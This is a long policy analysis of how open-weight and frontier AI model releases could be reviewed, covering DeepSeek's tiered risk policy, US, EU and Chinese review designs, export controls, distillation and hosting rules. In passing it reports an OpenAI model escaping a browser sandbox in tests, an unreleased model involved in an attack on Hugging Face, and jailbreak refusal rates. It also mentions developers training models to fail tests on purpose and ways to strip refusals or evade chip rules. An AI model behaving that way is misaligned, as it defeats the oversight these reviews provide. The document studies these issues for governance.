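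DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with the best existing models.

| Level | Skill in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek completes a red-line analysis, applies strict safeguards and gets approval from its ethics committee |
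| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee approves, and the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin |

According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, at L2 DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages. A model that is mediocre overall can still reach L3 in one area, so its danger is not judged from a general score.

At L3, DeepSeek must find its safety margin sufficient and record it internally before it publishes the weights. The margin is the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and a red line, which marks the risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

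The judges are mostly DeepSeek's own staff. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, policy, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. The company therefore decides where the lines are, how to test the model and whether the margin is wide enough. It plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

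The policy is still a big change for DeepSeek. The company had evaluated its models for frontier risks before, but Chinese developers did not announce the details of such work, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. In July 2026 DeepSeek was one of three companies, along with xAI and Mistral, to fail the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. An October count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. 刘 says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

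The tests also seem milder than a worst-case fine-tuning test. A model tested without the hosted service's guardrails still has its trained refusals, which people remove first from a downloaded copy.

Another weakness of the levels is that they depend on what other companies have already published. If GLM-5.3 is still the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks and would not need the committee's approval, even though GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Each time any company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish more dangerous models without the stricter checks, though it could reply that a model weaker than one already available adds little marginal risk. The red lines would limit this for models that match or exceed the best open one, unless DeepSeek moves those lines too.

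### Tiers set by someone other than the developer

The Centre for Future Generations had already proposed a tiered approach in *Beyond the binary*. The think tank wants openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", so developers would publish a powerful model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. DeepSeek similarly demands more evidence for more capable models. The main difference is that the Centre wants common standards, with AI safety institutes leading the work on risk thresholds and test methods. Ideally, these would become formal global standards, such as ISO certifications, but the Centre expects the formal process to be too slow for AI.

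The Centre uses two models from 2025 to illustrate the need for common standards. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common test to check. DeepSeek would examine such a model more closely under its new policy, but another developer could still use different tests and red lines.

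Institutes with different priorities would have to cooperate to set common thresholds. The Centre considers the UK institute strongly committed to the safety of frontier models, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. It also sees a risk that the EU will examine closed models rigorously while similarly capable open ones get little oversight.

The Centre recommends presenting the evidence as a "safety case", the format used by UK AISI. The developer makes a precise claim about the model, presents its evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For an open-weight model, the claim might be that a novice with a given budget could not retrain it to give useful help with a known biological weapon. A reviewer could look for a cheaper way to retrain the model, or ask whether the developer made a serious attempt to retrain it.

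Such a case could start from DeepSeek's internal record of its safety margin, which should already contain the company's estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for considering the margin sufficient. A government reviewer could ask for that record and repeat the most important tests. This would take less time than starting from nothing and would let someone outside DeepSeek disagree before the weights are public.

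## How a national review would run, from submission to decision

A government that wanted to check DeepSeek's record of its safety margin would need a procedure for obtaining the record and acting on it. The developer has to notify someone about the model and give them access. Testers examine the model and report what they find, someone decides whether and how to release it, and a developer who disagrees may want to appeal. The United States began using part of such a procedure in the summer of 2026, largely in secret and apparently only for closed models. A bill in Congress, two proposals by heads of AI companies, the EU's code of practice and China's filing rules handle the steps differently.

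### Six designs

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access. The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who were briefed.

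The American AI Security Act would turn this offer into a duty. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and could generally deploy it only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals from two heads of AI companies for reviewers modelled on existing American regulators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The agency could block releases from the day it began work. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body like FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to a federal agency. The body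 would start with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of access to the market. Sam Altman has proposed an international forum.

In the EU, a company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose models sends a "model report" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The report describes how the company assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. China's interim measures of 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

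| Design | Who decides on release | Time limit | Binding force | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | The developer | Up to 30 days' access | Voluntary on paper | Reportedly left out |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus up to 30 | Compulsory | No exemption reported |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | None reported | Compulsory | Same tests as closed models |
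| Hassabis's body | The developer at first, perhaps the body later | None reported | Voluntary at first | No separate rule reported |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, but the Commission can step in later | Report due by release, with limited extensions | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | Publishing weights counts as release |
| China's filing system | The Cyberspace Administration | None in the 2023 measures | Compulsory for public services | Publishing weights alone does not count |

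### How a developer learns that its model is covered

An American developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It cannot work this out alone because the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the White House briefing who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Another source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

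The order also limits the benchmarks to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was exceptional at virology but mediocre at hacking, even though Amodei and others expect the worst harm to come from biology.

The White House shared a draft of the rules with companies, which sent back changes, but it did not let those who saw the final text in August keep, scan or photograph a copy. Participants are therefore working largely from memory. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defended this, saying that the rules being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration had still not released the framework when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) examined it on 13 October.

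Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knows them can train a model to do well on them or to fail them on purpose. But this doesn't justify hiding the rule about who should submit a model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a workable approach, in which officials keep their benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen based on computing power or capability. Developers would then know in advance whether to expect a review.

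Secrecy is particularly awkward for companies that publish weights. Some told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model. They worry that customers will see closed models as "government-approved" and prefer them, so an exemption meant to spare open developers a burden could cost them sales.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 training operations, or after the provider learns that it will. This notice may come months before the model's release.

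Publishing weights is enough to trigger duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market, and its recitals list direct downloads as one way of doing so. A free download counts if the company offers it in the course of a commercial activity. Meta, which has published many open-weight models, declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

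China's measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering such a service. A laboratory that only uploads weights to Hugging Face therefore has nothing to file, but if it also runs a chatbot for Chinese users, it has to file the chatbot. Chinese guidance from 2024 gave developers an indirect incentive to file their models, because companies building public services on someone else's model were supposed to choose one already on file with the regulator.

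### Access, and what 30 days covers

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The text published by the White House gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Press reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release, but the text sets no limit on how long only these partners may have the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days with selected customers in the summer. A full 30-day review followed by a partner stage of that length would delay the public release by 42 days, unless the developer used the time for work it had to do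 anyway.

For an open-weight model, the partners should get only hosted access at this stage, because any of them could leak the weights.

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but it is too late for changes such as filtering the training data. For open models, an early consultation about data and a late test of the finished weights would be more useful together than either alone.

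During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs. Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which she takes to mean the developer's own staff. Such a limit would address the danger from internal use, which release rules don't cover. A company can use an unreleased model internally for months, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The limit would also make each day of review more expensive for the company.

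Under the American AI Security Act, developers would provide access to the model and information about its training, their safety tests and their deployment plans. For an open-weight model, the reviewer could use this information to check whether the developer had made a serious attempt at a worst-case fine-tuning test.

### Who does the testing, and whether there are enough testers

According to Nolan, officials from several parts of the administration will run the American reviews. The Gottheimer bill would give the job to the NSA, which has long experience finding and exploiting software flaws. But the bill also covers help a model could give with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and the NSA would probably need scientists from elsewhere to assess that.

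Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The government can grant clearances, but expanding capacity is harder because few people can attack a browser or judge a virology protocol, and AI companies pay them well. The FAA has a similar shortage and lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An AI agency might have to do the same, which would undermine the independence that is the purpose of a review.

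A small team can cause long delays even if it has enough time on average. Suppose developers submit 20 covered models a year and each takes one team 30 days. On average, 1.6 teams are busy:

20 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.6

Two teams should therefore be enough. But if five developers submit models in the same week, the teams finish two on day 30, two more on day 60 and the last on day 90. If release requires a decision, the fifth developer waits three months, which is longer than the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models when it came out. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the wider concern that limits on American releases slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals win customers abroad. More testers would shorten the queue, but each review would still take 30 days.

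The EU leaves most of the testing to the developer. Signatories of the code generally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The AI Office can demand access to the model and run its own evaluation, but it doesn't have to do so before release.

Under China's 2024 guidance, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern what the service might tell its users, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be able to build working exploits.

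### The Astra review

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented model to go through the American process, though nearly all of the documents come from OpenAI. In early August the company found that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber skills before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

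On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the protected area in which browsers run web pages, and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

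The next day Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, and called the review a "productive process". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that he stressed the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it". The model had been released by 9 September.

Neither the government nor OpenAI's announcement explains what the official testers found, how long they had the model, or whether they asked for changes. OpenAI rated the danger, chose the restrictions and announced the release, but it is unclear how much the officials influenced any of this. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see who is helping to shape the framework. A short public summary could meet part of her objection without revealing how to carry out an attack.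 It might list the risks tested, the number of days testers had access, and any conditions they recommended.

The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios. Reviewers would want to know about such incidents, because a real break-in to someone's servers reveals something about the model that tests on a simulated network may miss. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

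In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other protections included stricter limits for risky accounts and automatic monitoring that can stop a task. Reviewers could not reasonably accept these protections for an open-weight model, because they all rely on trained refusals or controls on OpenAI's servers.

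### Fable 5 and the charge of licensing in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the instruction covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country, so the controls could apply to people inside the country. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

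Anthropic said the department had cited a vague risk that someone could compromise the models, but had given the company no details of any method, even a limited one, that had bypassed the safeguards and led to harm. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks that other public models did not share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). By then, Fable had been unavailable for two weeks.

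The government may have had classified evidence that Stamos did not see. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for alarming Washington in April with his account of Mythos, but conceded that the account had "some truth to it" because the model had advanced cyber capabilities.

The next case was OpenAI, which had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June but, at the government's request, offered it only to about 20 approved customers. OpenAI described this as a short-term step that should not become the default. On 8 July the administration gave the company the "green light" for a broad launch, in the words of an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

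The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained to Nolan about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

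The order rules out using its framework to create a licensing requirement, and a developer can lawfully decline to take part. Just Security points out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law to impose licensing. There is no public evidence that it has punished a company for refusing a review. Fable was already on the market when Commerce intervened, so the intervention looks more like a product recall than the denial of a licence. The Center itself accepts that another administration might have done the same.

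Still, the critics are right about the practical effect on GPT-5.6. For 12 days OpenAI held off selling a finished product widely because officials had asked it to. In one respect this is worse for developers than a formal licence, because an applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision by a certain date and can challenge a refusal. American AI companies instead face case-by-case interventions, which Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy". The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners "chaotic" and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

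Export controls would work badly against open weights. American export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has already published for everyone. Officials would therefore have to act before publication, when an American court would be most likely to ask whether they were suppressing speech.

### What happens if the reviewer is late

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days and allows one 30-day extension. If the government doesn't complete the process in time, the developer may deploy the model. This prevents officials from blocking a release by never finishing a review, but it also means a shortage of testers leads to unreviewed releases. In the example of five models and two teams, the extended deadline for the fifth model passes on day 60, just as a team becomes free to start on it.

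A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would put the burden on the developer. According to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue could afford the minimum fine of $30 million for launching a hosted model a month early, though a daily fine can still give it a reason to take the service down. The fine has much less effect once weights are public, because the developer can't end the harm by complying.

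Lawmakers could set different defaults for hosted access and for weights if the NSA missed its deadline. The developer could start selling hosted access at once, but would have to wait a further fixed period, say 30 days, before releasing the weights. The company would earn some money from the model in the meantime, and an overworked reviewer would have more time before an irreversible release. The second deadline would have to be firm, or officials could effectively ban a release by delaying it indefinitely.

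Under EU rules, developers don't have to wait for an answer from the AI Office before releasing a model. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send a short interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But thousands of people could download an open-weight model before the AI Office had read the report.

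### Appeals and free speech

A developer can appeal little under the American framework. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the government would reply that taking part was voluntary. Export controls are binding, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control law from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

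Other regulators offer more ways to appeal. Companies can challenge final FAA orders in a federal appeals court. Brokers disciplined by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then to a court. Companies can contest the European Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model. The government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress could override it.

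Anyone who thinks the reviewer of an open-weight model was too lenient, such as another agency with contrary evidence, would have to object before publication.

American developers could also appeal on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance, known as prior restraint. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Combs that the June interventions were a "power grab" over an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". No appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing weights counts as speech.

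The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final judgment. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did.

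One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them to share their work, and other researchers study them. Opponents reply that programmers write source code for one another to read, whereas nobody wrote the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 or could learn much from reading them. On this view, weights are more like a machine than a document, even if the First Amendment protects a paper that explains how to build them. The DVD case suggests that a court could treat weights as speech but still allow a rule about their dangerous functions.

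Even if weights are speech, a review isn't automatically unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed period for the decision and a prompt court ruling. It also put the burden of going to court and proving the case on the censor. A law with a deadline, public criteria and quick judicial review would be much more likely to survive a challenge than a compulsory version of the present framework, which has a classified threshold and no appeal. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline of sixty days, which might be too long for a film, but a court could accept that a model takes longer to review.

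The administration would also need Congress to act. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic or political importance, so extending an old statute to cover the publication of weights would be risky.

### Who pays, and who writes the tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated review. Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and critics fear that the largest companies will write rules that protect them from competition. Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in July. The American framework gives these critics some support, since a handful of companies helped edit rules that their smaller competitors may not read.

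Hassabis's body would be the most exposed to this problem because the companies it reviews would fund it. But that funding need not give them control. If the largest developers had to pay a levy, for instance in proportion to their computing power, none could threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result. A federal agency could also approve the test standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules. Taxes could fund Amodei's agency, but it would still need to recruit people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate.

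A sensible threshold would spare most small developers, but it might still apply to a start-up whose model is cheap to train but dangerous. If preparing for a review costs $2 million, that is 0.2 percent of a $1 billion training budget and 20 percent of a $10 million one. The reviewer could pay for the tests for such start-ups, which would cost the public little if there were few of them.

### Congress since the November elections

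Congress has not passed a review law. The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new members take their seats in January, and any bill the old Congress has not passed by then expires. The American AI Security Act is still with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If it expires, Gottheimer and Lawler would have to introduce it again.

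On 17 November, Gottheimer repeated his call for compulsory reviews. His bill would have the NSA do them, although Senate appropriators had proposed about $77 million more for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend hospitals and power grids.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", so the two Democrats disagree about who should run it.

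More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked that the government have the authority to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats disagree about whether a special committee should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

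Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats will have about 60 percent of the House and 56 percent of the Senate. So a compulsory review of the kind his June order ruled out would need his signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

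## How a review rule could reach models published abroad

Even if Congress made reviews compulsory, the law would bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek only where they depend on something in the United States. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and many other developers build on them. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A foreign government can't order a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou to submit a model for review and wait for the result before releasing it. But it may have power over the chips the laboratory trains on, the closed models it learns from, the sites that host its weights, or some of its customers.

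### Chips and rented computing power

The United States can restrict access to chips months before there is a model to test. Its export rules already kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but these companies could apparently still rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to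 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A rough calculation shows what a company could still train with that many chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, about 40 percent of its peak, then 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. The last two rows use the hypothetical distilled and fine-tuned models from the earlier discussion of compute thresholds.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100 chips |
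|---|---|---|
| A model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| The distilled model | 1.9 × 10^23 | 7 days |
| The fine-tuning run | 3 × 10^20 | 17 minutes |

So the rule would slow down large training runs much more than distillation or a short round of fine-tuning.

A company could try to evade the rule by renting through an intermediary that hides its ownership. It could also run separate experiments in several unconnected data centres, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat missing information as a red flag. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points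 out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals.

The rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, so a Chinese developer gains nothing under it by testing its models well. A government could instead offer licences to developers that submit their models for review before publishing the weights. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it would also give more computing power to companies that Washington wants to slow down for military reasons.

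### Limits on distillation

A developer that lacks chips can save computation through distillation. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. That is about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might produce as many, so a company has to look for groups of accounts that share payment details, send similar prompts or are active in shifts, rather than just for heavy users.

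A government could require AI companies to verify large customers' identities and to warn one another about suspicious accounts. Honest customers would lose some privacy, and distillers could still use resellers. It is also unclear whether American export law could help. The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a prompt and receives a reply.

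Distillation limits also become less useful as open models improve. A developer that wants to distill GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can run the weights on its own servers, where no one else can count its requests.

### Export controls on the weights

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. American export rules can cover weights kept on a company's private servers, but they generally do not cover published weights, and posting weights on a public website such as Hugging Face counts as publication.

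The government can change this rule. In 2020 it made an exception for computer files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, which remain under export control even if someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would apply to American developers and websites, but would do little about weights that a Chinese company uploads in China. It would also face the same free-speech objections as an American licence for publishing weights.

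In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The controls did not cover open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The government never enforced them, and November's chip rule formally rescinds them.

China's export controls could apply to Chinese developers before they publish a model. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of large models, including their weights. The draft covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters, which include Kimi K3, and models in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists a further threshold of 10^26 training operations, which no released Chinese model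 was thought to have crossed.

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The government also promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An automatic licence would not delay a release, though officials could learn from the application which weights were about to become public. To turn the procedure into a safety review, China would have to make the licence depend on test results.

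### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could in principle require it to host a covered model only after a review. The company could check a new upload's size and developer, and hold it until the review was finished. It could also recognise an exact copy of a known file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would miss a fine-tuned or merged version. Developers could also use a site in another country or share the file directly between users' computers.

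Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, because few people own the servers needed to run K3. The providers could apply most of the safeguards that the developer of a closed model uses. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish best practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. It also wants the department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. The assessment would come too late to stop the first downloads, but cloud companies could use it to decide which requests to block.

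Hosts may know little about a model's origins. NVIDIA's model catalogue lists K3's training data as undisclosed. A hosting rule could require the developer to give a reviewer this information before an American company offers the model.

Such duties would affect small models much less, because someone who can run a model on a laptop needs no cloud provider. A large company or a foreign intelligence service could also avoid them by running K3 on its own servers.

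### Access to the EU market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source. This gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the office still has to get documents and payment from the company itself.

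The fines matter most to companies that do business in Europe. A start-up with a worldwide turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because that limit is higher than 3 percent of its turnover, which is €6 million. But the Commission might struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European staff, customers or bank accounts. An order to withdraw the model could remove it from European sites and services without affecting copies that people had already downloaded.

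A developer could avoid some of these duties by excluding Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with some of its multimodal Llama models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market can count as the model's provider. The duties would then fall on that company, which the EU can reach but which may not know enough about how the model was trained to evaluate it properly.

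### Government purchases and corporate users

After a model is published abroad, a government can still decide whether its own agencies use it. An American order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems. The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would go further. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Like the American AI Security Act, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

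On 20 November, the House committees on homeland security and on China published a report on American companies' use of these models. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

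The report's main usage figure comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, where 60 percent of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026). That puts the Chinese share of American requests there between 30 and 60 percent. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can also run them on their own servers. But OpenRouter's data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the share in the whole economy could be lower. The National Law Review's figure of 61 percent is a different measure, the Chinese share of all tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, including requests from outside the United States.

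The committees also examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built a coding model for its product Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These cases show why companies choose Chinese models, and price is a large part of the reason. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a hosted service, though the report doesn't compare the costs of running models in-house. The cases don't show how many companies make that choice.

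Political pressure can change such choices without a law. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But a general ban would need rules for modified models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up. The answer would affect many businesses, since nearly half of the founders surveyed by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products.

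Procurement rules could support a review by requiring government agencies to accept only models that had passed one, regardless of where the models were developed. A Chinese developer could then win customers by submitting its model and passing. As MeriTalk describes it, the FIREWALL Act would not give developers this incentive, because it bars models for being Chinese.

### Kimi K3, from chips to copies

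Moonshot's K3 shows how these measures might have worked on a real model.

| Stage | What a government could have done | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Restrict the chips Moonshot could rent abroad | BIS issued its detailed rule only in November |
| During training | Make AI companies look for distillation | Fake accounts and frequent changes of access |
| Hosted launch, 16 July | Test K3 and ask Moonshot to wait | No foreign government could order a delay |
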